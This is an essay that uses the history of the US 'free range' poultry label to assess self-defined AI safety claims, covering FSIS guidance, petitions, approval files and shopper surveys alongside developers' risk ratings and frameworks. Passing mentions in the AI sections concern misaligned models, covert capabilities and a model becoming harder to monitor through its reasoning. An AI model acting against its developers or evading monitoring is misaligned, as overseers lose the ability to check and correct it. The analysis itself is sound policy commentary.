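# Safety labels that producers define for themselves: what US free-range poultry suggests about AI safety claims

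## What is a producer-defined label, and why compare poultry with AI?

A producer-defined label is a claim about a product whose meaning the seller sets, either wholly or within a loose official minimum. "Free range" on American chicken is one example. The producer decides how large the outdoor area is and what grows on it, and a shopper cannot tell either from the meat. Customers choosing an AI model meet similar claims. In June 2026 the developer Anthropic launched a model that it said it had "made safe for general use" (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic chose which dangers the word "safe" would cover, and a customer may use the model for months without finding out how dangerous it could be in other hands.

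Poultry labels have a much longer record than AI safety claims, so their history might help predict how AI safety claims will develop. Whether it does depends on the details of both industries and on a few distinctions that are easy to overlook.

"Free range" has a thin official definition in the US, although critics often describe it as undefined. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the US Department of Agriculture that approves meat and poultry labels, has never written the term into regulation. But in its guideline on animal-raising claims, FSIS (2024) asks poultry producers to document "continuous, free access to the outside" through the birds' normal growing cycle. By contrast, FSIS does not define "humanely raised" in either its regulations or its guidance.

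Oddly, "humanely raised" has a less definite meaning than "free range" but comes with more explanation. FSIS approves "humanely raised" only if the package names whoever set the standard and either explains the standard or gives a web address for it. The agency's model wording begins "TMB Ranch Defines Raised with Care as". A producer can print "free range" on poultry without explaining the term.

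### The basic terms

A label claim is a seller's voluntary statement about a quality of its product, on the package or in published material. "Grass-fed" on a pack of beef is an example, and USDA (2024) calls all such animal-raising statements "voluntary marketing claims". Similarly, an AI safety claim is a developer's public statement that a model, product or company practice is safe, is low-risk or meets a safety standard.

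Most of these claims concern a credence attribute, a quality that buyers cannot check even after using the product. People who eat a chicken can tell whether it is tender, but not whether it ever went outdoors. Similarly, a week of using an AI model will show a buyer whether it writes good code, but not whether it would help a stranger attack a power grid.

A label's official meaning can come from a codified definition or from guidance. A codified definition is set in a statute or regulation and binds everyone who uses the term. "Organic" has one, in the federal organic regulations. Guidance is an agency's published advice on how it applies the law, and it lacks the force of law. The outdoor-access standard for "free range" is guidance, and FSIS states in the guideline that its contents "are not meant to bind the public in any way". The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because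 regulations require producers to get FSIS approval before using such a claim, and FSIS explains in the guideline what it will approve.

Substantiation is the evidence a seller gives to support a label claim. For "free range" poultry, it includes a written description of the birds' housing and a signed, dated account of how the farm raises them. Without visiting the farm, FSIS staff read these documents, and inspectors at the processing plant later check that the company keeps a compliant label record on file.

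A self-declaration is a claim the seller makes without an outside check. A placard above the meat counter praising a farm's care for its hens is purely a self-declaration, because FSIS does not review placards, pamphlets or websites, though the law still requires them to be truthful. A "free range" label on the package is slightly stronger because an official has read the producer's own account.

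Third-party certification is a finding by an organisation other than the buyer or seller that a product or company meets a stated standard. For example, an animal-welfare body may audit a farm against the body's own published rules and then let the producer print its logo. FSIS "strongly encourages" certification because its own jurisdiction is limited. But the company being audited may have written the standard itself. This can happen under the USDA's Process Verified Program, in which government auditors visit a company's facilities and confirm that it follows the standard. Similarly, in AI, outside reviewers often assess a developer's claim on the developer's own terms.

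### Meaning gap and label drift

People tend to confuse two complaints about labels. A meaning gap is the difference, at a given time, between what a label requires and what readers think it means. Label drift occurs when the practice behind a label weakens over time while the label stays the same.

A gap between what shoppers expect and what a label requires needs different evidence from drift in what farms do under that label. If a survey finds that most shoppers picture chickens on grass, while the standard requires only access to the outside, that establishes a gap, but the gap may have existed since the label first appeared. To show drift, a researcher needs at least two dated measurements of practice under the same wording, such as how much time birds spent outdoors in two different years. Either can also occur alone. Shoppers may come to expect more while farms carry on as before,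 which widens the gap without any drift. Farms may also do less each year while shoppers' expectations fall at the same pace, so that practice drifts but the gap stays the same. Survey results are much easier to get than farm records from twenty years ago, which is probably why people so often offer surveys as proof of drift.

Criticism of FSIS mostly concerns the gap. In its November 2024 *Comments to USDA FSIS on Updated Label Approval Guidelines*, the Animal Welfare Institute argues that the new guideline does "not go far enough" to keep claims such as "free range" and "humanely raised" from misleading buyers. The institute did credit the agency with a more meaningful definition of "pasture raised". FSIS now encourages producers to document that animals spent most of their lives on land mostly covered with rooted plants. Here the label's wording stayed the same while the standard behind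 it rose, which is the reverse of drift, although FSIS only encourages the extra documentation.

False labels are a separate problem. Government scientists tested liver and kidney samples from 196 cattle at 84 slaughter plants for more than 180 veterinary drugs. USDA reported that they found antibiotic residues in about 20% of the samples from the "raised without antibiotics" market. Buyers had understood the label, but it was untrue for the animals with residues. A single round of tests cannot show whether compliance was getting worse.

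In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' or users' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This was not drift, although it looks like it, because Anthropic changed the label when its assessment got worse. Drift would have meant keeping "very low" while the facts or the tests behind it got worse.

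The thresholds are a better place to look for drift. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document behind that change, lists updated thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. A revised threshold may be stricter or looser than the old one, so a revision alone is not evidence of drift. But it does mean that "below the threshold" can mean different things in different years.

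### The kinds of AI safety claim

AI safety claims come in at least five kinds: plain adjectives, risk levels the developer has named, stated risk ratings, statements that the developer complies with its own framework, and seals from outside organizations. Readers can learn much more from some kinds than from others.

Plain adjectives give the least information. When Anthropic called Claude Fable 5 "safe for general use", the claim relied on safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, which happened on average in under 5% of sessions. The company offered the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some of those safeguards lifted. So "safe" described the model together with its safeguards. Comparative adjectives are common too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release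 of its model GPT-6 Astra, describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor and as behaving "more responsibly" in browsing and workplace settings. These comparisons don't show how safe either model is. OpenAI also disclosed there that Astra had become harder to monitor through its written reasoning, so one adjective may have to cover both improvements and setbacks.

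A risk level named by an AI developer is defined by a written test. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. This is a frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. OpenAI explained that a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. That test is far more definite than the word "safe", and the label, unlike any poultry claim, is unflattering on its face. But OpenAI wrote the test, decides what counts as "many" or "hardened", and judges the result. It has described the framework, first published in December 2023, as a guide for its own planning.

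A stated risk rating sums up a developer's evidence in a word or two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The distinction matters to the company, which in June corrected the summary of an earlier system card from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document, according to the changelog that Anthropic (2026) attached. The August rating rests on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. A reader who wants to know what "low" means has to work through all eight, and several of them depend on further words like "unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

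Outsiders disagree about how well supported such ratings are. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's February finding that catastrophic risk from automated research and development was "very low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepted a "low" rating for misalignment risk in the model that followed in November. He also wrote that such marginal assessments are "ultimately" a matter of "vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call, which he thinks is usually a good one.

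When a developer states that it complies with its own framework, it is saying "we tested this model against our policy, and it is under the line". In its September system card, Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 did not cross its second threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which a model crosses if it can functionally replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic reached the same verdict on automated research because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress attributable to AI, and because the model was not close to substituting for Anthropic's researchers. Critics can dispute a published figure such as that doubling, as Mowshowitz did over the equivalent decision for Mythos 5.2, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

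An outside seal for AI, like the welfare logo on a chicken, would be an independent body's finding that a model meets a published safety standard. The closest established equivalent is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, but it covers an organisation's procedures rather than any particular model. METR's review is not a seal either, because it assessed an argument that Anthropic had made in terms of its own choosing. METR found that argument inadequate.

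### What a prediction would need

Resemblance between two sets of labels is not enough to support a prediction. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, makes a related comparison between greenwashing and "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating what a company's AI can do. Both rely on claims that outsiders find hard to verify and on vague words, such as "green" or "natural" without criteria and "smart" or "intelligent" without technical detail. The paper is conceptual, with a typology and examples rather than measurements. It deals mainly with inflated capability and touches on safety only through such things as ethics pledges with no policy or audits behind them. But Elsayed argues for "moving beyond analogy" to the mechanisms of signalling, verification and trust, and a comparison between poultry labels and AI safety claims must also examine those mechanisms.

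Poultry labels can inform us about AI safety claims only if the same mechanism affects both. The usual candidate is that buyers cannot tell whether a label reflects a demanding standard or one that is cheaper to meet, so the cheaper one earns just as much. This requires rival sellers to use the same word. Many developers can call a model "safe", so the mechanism could apply to that word. It applies less to "Critical" under OpenAI's framework or "low" in Anthropic's risk reports, because each term belongs to one company's scale.

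For the comparison to hold, the incentives would also have to be similar. A poultry producer gains from "free range" if shoppers pay extra for it, and saves money by providing as little range as the label allows. An AI developer wants customers too, but regulators, investors and its own staff also read its safety claims, and a frightening rating may advertise the model as powerful.

Poultry claims and AI safety claims are checked differently. FSIS must approve a poultry claim before the package goes on sale, though it relies on the producer's paperwork. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and runs most of the evaluations itself, with some outside testers. Independent researchers can keep testing an AI model after its launch, whereas shoppers can't tell from the meat how a chicken was raised.

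Even if the two cases were alike in all these ways, the poultry case could only support predictions of problems that have occurred with poultry. Evidence that shoppers misread "free range" would give some reason to expect people to misread "safe". But there would need to be evidence that farms themselves did less over time before the comparison gave any reason to expect AI developers to weaken their safety practices while still using the same word.

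## What does "free range" officially require on American poultry?

Poultry sold as "free range" must currently have access to the outside, but the birds need not go out. The wording of the requirement has changed several times, sometimes making it stricter and sometimes looser. A researcher who wants to find out whether farms now do less under the label therefore first has to know what it required at each date.

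### How a label gets approved

The Poultry Products Inspection Act, the federal statute that covers poultry labels, bans the sale of "misbranded" products, which include any with a false or misleading label. It also requires the Secretary of Agriculture to approve labels before the products go on sale, and the Secretary has delegated that job to FSIS. According to the legal summary in the Animal Welfare Institute's *Petition to Amend FSIS Labeling Regulations* (2016), the Act also lets the Secretary define standards for labels, withhold misleading labels and detain misbranded poultry. On that reading, the department could define "free range" by regulation without waiting for Congress.

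Federal meat and poultry regulations (9 CFR 412) let companies print most labels without showing them to FSIS first, as long as the labels follow the general rules. FSIS must individually approve labels with "special statements and claims", a category that still included claims about how animals were raised when FSIS (2025) reissued its guideline on label approval in December 2025.

A company that wants to sell "free range" chicken sends FSIS's labelling staff a sketch of the label, a written account of how the birds live, and an explanation of how it will trace the qualifying birds from slaughter to the shop and keep them apart from other birds. According to FSIS (2024), the staff then decide whether the documents support the claim, whether the claim is truthful and not misleading, and whether the label displays it prominently. One approval can cover a whole product line. A company can also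 change "chicken breast" to "chicken thigh" on an approved label without applying again, provided the same paperwork covers both. Inspectors can hold misbranded products at the plant, and FSIS can withdraw its approval of a misleading label.

All of this happens on paper or at the plant. In the notice announcing its *Labeling Guideline on Documentation Needed To Substantiate Animal Raising Claims* (2019), FSIS stated that it has no authority to regulate how farms raise animals. Outsiders cannot easily check the paperwork either. When commenters asked FSIS to put companies' supporting documents online, it replied that a public database would be "overly cumbersome". Anyone can file a freedom-of-information request, but FSIS may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

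FSIS also reads the ban on misleading labels fairly narrowly, and has historically taken it to cover material misrepresentations about the "inherent characteristics of the food itself". It does not regard farming practices as material facts about meat, so in the same notice it refused to make companies disclose whether their animals had received antibiotics. A company therefore does not have to say how its chickens lived, and FSIS asks for evidence only if the company makes a claim.

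Eggs sold in their shells follow different rules. FSIS oversees egg products, such as liquid and dried egg, while the Food and Drug Administration oversees the labelling of shell eggs. USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service grades shell eggs for packers who pay for the service. On cartons with the USDA grade shield, "free range" means that the hens could roam inside their house and had continuous access to the outdoors during their laying cycle. On cartons without the shield, the claim is subject only to the general ban on misleading food labels, which is probably why Consumer Reports, as quoted by the Animal Welfare Institute, described free-range claims on eggs as "not regulated at all".

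### How the wording changed

The institute's petition reproduces most of the older wordings, which are inconsistent. In late 2015, under the glossary on FSIS's website, producers only had to show that the poultry "has been allowed access to the outside", with no minimum time. Consumer Reports told its readers that USDA would accept five minutes of open air a day.

An FSIS leaflet on turkeys from September 2011 was much stricter. It required "continuous, free access to the out-of-doors for over 51% of their lives", and birds in a northern climate did not count as free range if they stayed indoors all winter. A producer could have read either document and taken it as the rule. FSIS eventually accepted the institute's complaint about this inconsistency. In its final reply to the petition, FSIS (2024) thanked the institute for pointing out the problem and reported that it had updated two documents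 and removed inconsistent information from its website.

In its 2019 guideline, FSIS dropped the percentage and instead required producers to show continuous, free access to the outside throughout the birds' normal growing cycle. This made the wording stricter, since the earlier requirement covered just over half of a bird's life.

The 2019 text may have given companies with approved labels no reason to change anything on their farms, because FSIS staff had already been using the two phrases as if they meant the same thing. In a March 2011 email to the institute, a staff member described the test as access "for over 51% of their lives, i.e., through their normal growing cycle". In 2015 another gave the same formula with 50%. FSIS also said the 2019 text reflected its "longstanding policy".

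The newer wording could even be looser. "Throughout the growing cycle" can hardly mean from the day of hatching, because young chicks need to stay warm indoors. The welfare certifier Global Animal Partnership, at its highest levels, required outdoor access only from the age of four weeks for chickens and seven weeks for turkeys. A conventional American chicken is slaughtered at about seven weeks. If it could go outside from the age of four weeks, it would have access for three weeks, or about 43% of its life. That would fail a 50% test but might well pass a "growing cycle" test, depending on when the cycle starts, which the guideline doesn't specify.

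FSIS also changed its rule about weather. In 2019 it kept the older principle that birds are not free range if they stay in their housing all winter. In 2024 it replaced this with a rule for "extreme weather conditions", under which birds are not free range if they stay inside for the duration of the growing cycle. FSIS presented the change as a matter of readability, but the two rules can give different results. A chicken that hatches in early January and dies in late February might never go outside, yet it has not stayed in "all winter", so only the newer rule plainly excludes it. The newer rule is weaker for a turkey that is shut in from December to March but lives into spring, because that bird has not been inside for its whole growing cycle. FSIS still asks for proof of continuous access in such cases, which ought to exclude the turkey as well, but it is odd to have a special rule for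 birds that never go out if the general rule already covers them.

The requirements for the package itself, by contrast, became looser. According to comments that FSIS summarised in 2019, the first edition of the guideline, from October 2016, required producers to define "free range" and "pasture raised" on the label. It did not require this for "free roaming" and "pasture grown" if the animals had continuous outdoor access for at least 120 days a year. That threshold must have been written with cattle in mind, since few chickens live that long. Commenters found the distinction confusing, and FSIS resolved it for poultry by requiring no explanation for any of these terms.

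The agency's stated reason was that, after consulting the Agricultural Marketing Service in the 1990s, it had decided that "free range" and its synonyms needed no further explanation on poultry. If so, the 2016 guideline departed from that policy and the 2019 guideline restored it. Either way, a duty to explain the term appeared in 2016 and was gone by the end of 2019.

Under the 2024 guideline, only a small group of outdoor claims on poultry is exempt from being explained on the label. A beef producer has to explain "free range", and a chicken producer has to explain "cage free", for instance by adding that the chickens were never in cages. A poultry producer relying on its own paperwork can print "free range" alone, but if an outside body has certified the claim, FSIS approves the label only if it shows the certifier's name, web address and any logo it has.

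### What the access rule leaves open

Between August and December 2015, the Animal Welfare Institute sent questions about "free range" to askFSIS, the agency's public enquiry service. According to the replies, the label required no minimum number or size of doors. It also did not require outdoor space, or that any such space have vegetation or be able to hold a given number of birds. When the institute asked whether birds had to go outside or only have access, even where conditions discouraged them from using it, the staff member answered that they must have access. FSIS had no definition of "continuous, free access".

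The institute was told that a screened, roofed porch attached to the barn did not count as outdoor access for free-range poultry, because "that's not continuous access". USDA's organic programme accepted such porches at the time, so a certified organic chicken could have failed to qualify as free range.

The institute then asked about birds that had access for less than half of their lives. The first reply told producers in northern climates to state the number of days on which birds did *not* have access, but its example gave the number of days on which they did. A second reply confirmed that the label should give the days with access, and added that this "lets the consumer know the birds are not totally Free Range." The institute also asked whether a producer could use such a label for any reason, or only because of winter weather. The answer was that any reason would do as long as the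 label gave the number of days, as in the sample wording "Birds raised Free Range 19 days prior to Harvest".

Nineteen days is about 40% of a seven-week life. A label that gave the number of days would have been more informative than "free range" alone, because a shopper who knew how long chickens live could work out the share. The institute doubted that many shoppers would understand what the number meant, and in five years of research covering hundreds of free-range labels, it had not found one that gave such a number. The 2024 guideline has no sample label of this kind for poultry, but it allows a company to document either the whole of an animal's life or "the period of raising being referenced by the claim", so FSIS might still approve one.

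In December 2015, after an outbreak of avian flu, the institute asked whether producers had to remove the claim when officials advised them to keep their birds indoors. FSIS sent its general guidance on free-range claims again, which did not really answer the question.

The institute used these answers to describe a worst case, in which a barn has a single small door onto a small, barren lot and the door is open for only a few minutes each day. Most of this is fair, since FSIS's guidance does not rule out a small door or a barren lot. But opening the door for a few minutes a day is hard to reconcile with "continuous" access, even if the word has no official definition, and fits only the old glossary wording. The emails are also more than ten years old and came from staff answering enquiries. Still, FSIS has since revised its guideline twice without adding any figure for doors, space or vegetation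 to the free-range standard.

### The petition to define "free range"

In January 2016 the Animal Welfare Institute petitioned FSIS to write a definition into regulation. It proposed five conditions for any poultry sold as "free range", "free roaming" or "range grown":

- Birds can go outdoors continuously during daylight for at least 51% of their lives.
- The exits are large and numerous enough to give all birds ready, unhindered access.
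- The outdoor area has natural or artificial shelter against bad weather and overhead predators, and provides shade.
- Living vegetation that the birds can eat covers most of the area.
- Each chicken has at least 5 square feet outdoors, and each turkey, duck or goose at least 20.

The space rule, 5 square feet of range per bird, would have made the biggest difference. A conventional chicken has about half a square foot indoors by the end of its life, according to the institute. Under the rule, a flock of 20,000 would have needed 100,000 square feet of range, or about 2.3 acres. The petition would also have ended labels of the "19 days" type, because birds with less than 51% access could not have been sold under the claim, even if bad weather was the reason. Applicants would have had to send photographs, a signed affidavit and a care protocol covering every farm that supplied the product.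 The institute asked FSIS to put the same conditions into its guidance if it would not make a regulation.

The institute argued that the existing standard misled shoppers, who expect more than outdoor access, and that it harmed farmers. A farmer who pays for land and pasture has to compete with one who provides a small enclosure and sells at the same premium. If shoppers learn how little the label can mean and stop buying poultry that carries it, the first farmer loses the most.

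FSIS took more than eight years to give a final answer to the petition. In an interim reply, FSIS (2020) said it had treated the petition as a comment on its guideline and was asking the public for views on "free range". It received 9,118 comments. On 28 August 2024 it announced that it had "partially" granted the petition by updating the guideline, but would not codify a definition.

FSIS granted only a small part of what the institute had asked for. Its requirement of continuous access resembles the first of the five conditions. It did not adopt the other four for "free range", although it now encourages producers to document vegetation for "pasture raised". It also declined to require photographs or affidavits from every applicant, because the evidence needed "could vary according to circumstances".

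### Is FSIS right not to codify?

FSIS justified its refusal by saying that farming practices vary and keep developing, so a list of codified claims would be impractical to maintain. It said fixed definitions could hold back better methods, and a producer that improved its practices to meet shoppers' changing expectations could lose the right to a claim. It also said that small companies could not afford to revise their labels and that fewer companies would use the claims, leaving shoppers with less choice. FSIS considers its label-by-label review effective already. It did not argue that the law prevents it from writing a definition.

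The institute answers some of these points better than others. Its five conditions are mostly minimums, so a farm could give each chicken 50 square feet and still call it free range. FSIS offered no example of a free-range method that a definition would have blocked. The example in its Federal Register notice is "humanely raised", a much vaguer claim whose meaning, according to FSIS, has changed over time among both producers and consumers. FSIS also describes its own standard as longstanding, which makes it hard to argue that practices change too fast for a fixed standard.

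A detailed definition could still give the wrong result. A farm that keeps its birds under dense trees, where little grass grows, might fail the vegetation condition even if the birds prefer the cover. A flock that stays indoors for most of its life on official advice about avian flu would lose the label through no fault of the farmer. The institute would presumably reply that such birds were not free range, and that a label should describe how a bird lived, whatever the reason. That seems right for the flu case. The tree case is a better argument for FSIS, but it counts more against the wording of one condition than against having a definition.

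The point about changing expectations of "free range" is hard to assess without surveys from different years. FSIS cited none in its reply, and the institute's poll covers only November 2015. Changing expectations would be a reason to review a definition from time to time, but they do little to support the current standard, which FSIS has not tied to expectations at all.

Cost is the most practical objection, though FSIS did not put a figure on it in either the letter or the notice. A long transition could keep down the expense of printing new labels, and FSIS already sets common start dates for new labelling rules. Its codified rule on "Product of USA" claims, for example, took effect on 1 January 2026. The larger cost would fall on farms with too little land, which would have to buy or fence more or give up the claim. FSIS counts that as a loss of choice for shoppers, while the institute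 sees it as the purpose of the rule, because it considers those farms' labels misleading. Which view is right depends on whether shoppers would want the cheaper product if they knew how its birds had lived.

FSIS's last reason, that its review already works, is the weakest. Reviewers can only compare an application with a standard. If the standard doesn't specify how much space birds need, an application that honestly describes a tiny yard meets it, however carefully reviewers read it. The institute also reviewed approval files and reported that FSIS had approved some labels with no supporting evidence on file. FSIS responded by listing in the guideline the documents companies should send, which may fix the missing paperwork but doesn't make the standard any stricter.

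FSIS's lack of authority over farms can be used to argue both for and against codifying definitions. In 2019 FSIS argued against it because definitions might restrict farms that it has no power to regulate. Requiring 5 square feet per bird would certainly be awkward when FSIS cannot send anyone to measure the yard, but it already requires outdoor access without being able to send anyone to check the door. The institute's proposed photographs would have helped a little with verification, and on-farm audits by independent certifiers would help more. FSIS now recommends certification, but in 2019 it declined to make it compulsory because of the cost to small firms.

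FSIS has a reasonable case against putting exact figures into a regulation, which is slow to change, but a much weaker case against the institute's alternative request for guidance. In 2019 it said it saw no need to define such claims in guidance because case-by-case review was enough. But guidance is easy to revise, as FSIS showed in 2019 and 2024, so most of its worries about innovation and shifting expectations do not apply. FSIS could have used a sentence or two of the guideline to recommend exits large enough for all the birds, or some shade.

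### The free-speech objection

Another group, the animal-rights organisation People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), petitioned FSIS in July 2022 to stop reviewing and approving animal-raising claims and to rescind its guidelines on them. PETA argued that FSIS has no authority over farms and so should not approve claims about what happens on them, and that its approvals let misleading claims through.

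FSIS refused to stop approving animal-raising claims. Part 412 requires a company to get approval before using such a claim, so without approvals no producer could lawfully print one, even if it were true. FSIS wrote that this would "raise significant free speech issues" and could be unconstitutional.

The free speech objection to PETA's proposal is a good one, but it depends on FSIS still requiring approval after it stops granting it. FSIS could avoid the ban by letting companies print claims about how animals were raised without prior review, as it does with many other label statements. Producers would then be free to speak, but shoppers would lose the only official check before sale. FSIS did not raise free speech in its reply to the Animal Welfare Institute, where the objection would have been weaker. A definition of "free range" would stop producers from using the term for birds that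 did not meet it, but they could still use other words to describe truthfully how the birds had lived.

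## How have producers used the label, and what do shoppers think it means?

FSIS approves free-range labels based on paperwork, so its approval files are the best available record of how producers have used the label. In 2011, the Animal Welfare Institute requested the files on 20 brands under the Freedom of Information Act. It had received none by 2014 and then sued the agency for undue delay. The institute received more than 2,000 pages in early 2015 through settlement negotiations.

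### What the files contained

The Animal Welfare Institute published its analysis that December in *USDA Gives Producers Free Rein over “Free Range” Product Labels* (2015). It covered 88 products from 23 brands, mostly chicken and turkey. For 17 products, the institute found no evidence to support the claim. For 44, or half, the producer had sent only a short affidavit, a signed statement about how the birds lived. The other 27 had a certificate from an organic certifier, Global Animal Partnership or both.

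The figure of 17 is the most damaging to FSIS but also the least certain. The institute concluded that producers had sent no evidence and that FSIS had approved the labels anyway. But in a letter that the institute attached to its petition, FSIS said only that repeated searches had found "no responsive records" for 16 listed products. (The seventeenth, a chicken sold as Ranger, is not on that list.) This means FSIS found no applications at all for the 16, rather than applications with the evidence missing. FSIS may have approved these labels without evidence, which would be a failure of review. It may also have lost the files, or the companies may never have applied, which would be failures elsewhere in the system.

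The files for over 80% of the products did hold some evidence that birds could go outside, and the institute wrote that the claim "holds some value", particularly compared with claims such as "humanely raised". Of the 88 products, 17 had no records, which leaves 71, or just under 81%, so the institute was counting every product with any paperwork, however brief.

Some of the affidavits were fairly specific. The most common wording came from a supplier called Pitman Farms, which kept its chickens inside for three weeks, then opened doors onto yards attached to the barns until the birds went to market. A chicken slaughtered at seven weeks would have had outdoor access for about 57% of its life, enough to pass the 51% test that FSIS staff were using. Pitman's turkeys moved to range pens at six or seven weeks, with about eight square feet each. There was no official minimum, but this was less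 than half of the 20 square feet that the institute later proposed.

Other producers described quite different outdoor access under the same claim. Shelton's supplier kept young turkeys in outdoor pens after the first four to six weeks and never confined them in a building again. Norbest gave its turkeys outdoor access only from March through December. BN Ranch told FSIS that its turkeys could go out at about 35 days, but its label gave a later age, eight weeks.

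Of the 71 documented products in the institute's table, 65 rely on wording from two suppliers, Pitman Farms and Diestel Turkey Ranch, whose birds other companies also sold under their own brands. Diestel had 20 products in the table, including 12 that differed mainly in cut or seasoning. The institute also chose which brands to ask about. Its percentages therefore describe a set of labels and may be a poor guide to the share of free-range birds or farms that met any particular standard.

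### Why some certificates did not prove outdoor access

Third-party certificates prove outdoor access only if the certifier requires it, although they should otherwise be the strongest evidence in the files because an auditor has visited the farm. Global Animal Partnership, which rates farms in steps, does not require outdoor access at Steps 1 and 2. From Step 3, birds must be able to go out continuously during daylight, weather permitting, and plants must cover a quarter of the outdoor area, rising to half at Step 4 and three-quarters at Step 5.

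The institute found that FSIS had accepted certificates at every level. Diestel's Black Forest Turkey, which carried the equivalent claim "range grown", had a certificate for Step 1 only. Two other Diestel products had certificates for both Step 1 and Step 3, and a fourth had certificates for Steps 2 and 3.

A low step does not show that the turkeys lived indoors. A farm with a good range could be rated Step 1 because it missed an unrelated requirement of the higher steps. Diestel had also sent affidavits stating that its turkeys could go out from about 35 days of age. Alternatively, the two certificates might have covered different farms, some with a range and some without. FSIS could have asked, but the institute saw no sign in the files that anyone had.

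Even Step 3 allowed much less than the word "range" suggests. For chickens, the outdoor area only had to be a quarter as large as the indoor area, which the institute compared to giving each bird the space of a CD case. It argued that farms with so little room failed even FSIS's definition because the whole flock could not go out at once. That argument is a stretch. The certificate was adequate for FSIS's standard, which was weak because it set no minimum space.

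Organic certificates supported five products, but a farm could hold one and still use the roofed porches that FSIS rejected. A single brand may also buy from hundreds of farms, and the files did not show how many of them held the certificate.

Farms can also change their practices after an audit. In 2015 the activist group Direct Action Everywhere reported finding turkeys shut indoors at a Diestel farm rated Step 3. The company said it had kept them indoors at the USDA's request because of avian flu. The institute acknowledged that it did not know whether any meat from those birds had been sold as "range grown". A shopper might have learned nothing about that flock from a certificate and an affidavit, even if both were accurate when the company submitted them.

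### What shoppers expect

In October 2015, the Harris Poll surveyed 2,013 American adults online for the Animal Welfare Institute. It asked what a "free range" label on poultry should mean and let people tick as many answers as they liked.

| What the label should mean | Share who ticked it | Did FSIS require it in 2015? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inspects the farm to verify the claim | 70% | No |
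| All birds can go outside regularly in daylight | 70% | Partly: access, but no minimum number or size of doors |
| There is enough outdoor space for every bird | 65% | No |
| Plants cover at least part of the outdoor area | 61% | No |
| Birds have shade and protection from weather or predators | 60% | No |

Critics of the label tend to quote the 70% who expected birds to be able to go outdoors, but that expectation is the closest to the official rule. Expectations about space, vegetation and inspection differ more from the rule, which does not cover those subjects.

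The poll probably overstates how much shoppers expect. The institute paid for it and, three months later, petitioned FSIS for a definition that covered most of the same features. Someone who had never thought about vegetation could tick that box because it sounded nice. In the institute's printed questionnaire, this question also came after others about humane treatment, dirt lots and screened porches. And the question was what the label *should* mean, so a shopper who knew how little "free range" guaranteed, and resented it, would have ticked every box.

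The institute also reported that only 10% of people accepted a dirt lot too small for all the birds. This question also asked people to tick whatever they found acceptable, so those who left the box empty did not necessarily object, and 26% said they were not at all sure.

A survey from the following April gives a better idea of what people think the label means. The polling firm Lake Research Partners conducted it for the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA), questioning 1,000 adults who bought or ate meat, eggs or dairy products. *Results from a Recent Survey of American Consumers* (Meadow and Ulibarri, 2016) reported that 65% thought the words "free range" ensured that the animal had spent most of its time in a pasture, which the label does not ensure for poultry.

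This survey is also imperfect because the ASPCA campaigns on farm animals, the statement covered beef and dairy as well as poultry, and people often agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. Respondents did not agree with everything, though, as only 35% believed that most farm animals get pain relief for procedures such as castration and beak cutting. But 63% thought "cage free" on eggs or meat meant that the animal had been outdoors, which suggests that many shoppers associate several different labels with the same general picture of a pleasant farm.

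In 2023, FSIS treated "pasture raised" as a synonym for "free range", and the chicken company Perdue asked it to stop. Perdue Foods' *Petition Regarding FSIS's "Pasture Raised" claims* (2023) cites a 2020 Harris survey of 1,801 meat shoppers, 56% of whom thought "pasture raised" meant that chickens spent most of their lives on pasture. Only 13% thought the label could include chickens that did not necessarily go outdoors, which the standard allowed. In a second survey, of 409 potential buyers, nearly 73% of those who believed the label guaranteed some time on pasture said they would be less likely to consider the chicken if they learned there was no such guarantee.

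These results apply only loosely to "free range", because the word "pasture" itself suggests grass. Perdue also stood to gain from a stricter definition. It already sold chickens that spent at least 51% of their lives on pasture, and the change would have kept cheaper producers from using the same words. All three sponsors wanted tighter standards or more certification, so they had little reason to ask questions that might make the existing rules look adequate.

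University researchers have less at stake, but they have mostly studied eggs. Ochs, Wolf and colleagues (2018) found that the American public sees essentially the same benefits in cage-free aviaries as in free-range systems. Aviaries are indoor houses where hens can move between levels, and people thought both systems improved on conventional cages for the hens' health, stress and behaviour. If many buyers mainly want the hens to be out of cages, a small or barren yard may disappoint them less than the Harris figures suggest.

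*A Cage Is a Cage, Unless You Educate*, a 2022 Australian experiment, found that few participants could define "free-range" at the start. After some of them watched a video on the advantages and drawbacks of different hen housing, fewer of that group said they would *always* buy free-range eggs. Their earlier loyalty may have rested on a vague or flattering idea of the label. But the video also introduced them to furnished cages, a roomier kind of cage, and the researchers noted that some may have liked having another option.

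These surveys are good evidence that most people expect more from "free range" than the outdoor access the label requires, because sponsors with different interests all found this using different questions. The size of the gap is much less certain. Only one of the surveys asked Americans what they think "free range" means, and it covered all animal products at once, so its 65% figure is a rough estimate for poultry.

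### What shoppers will pay

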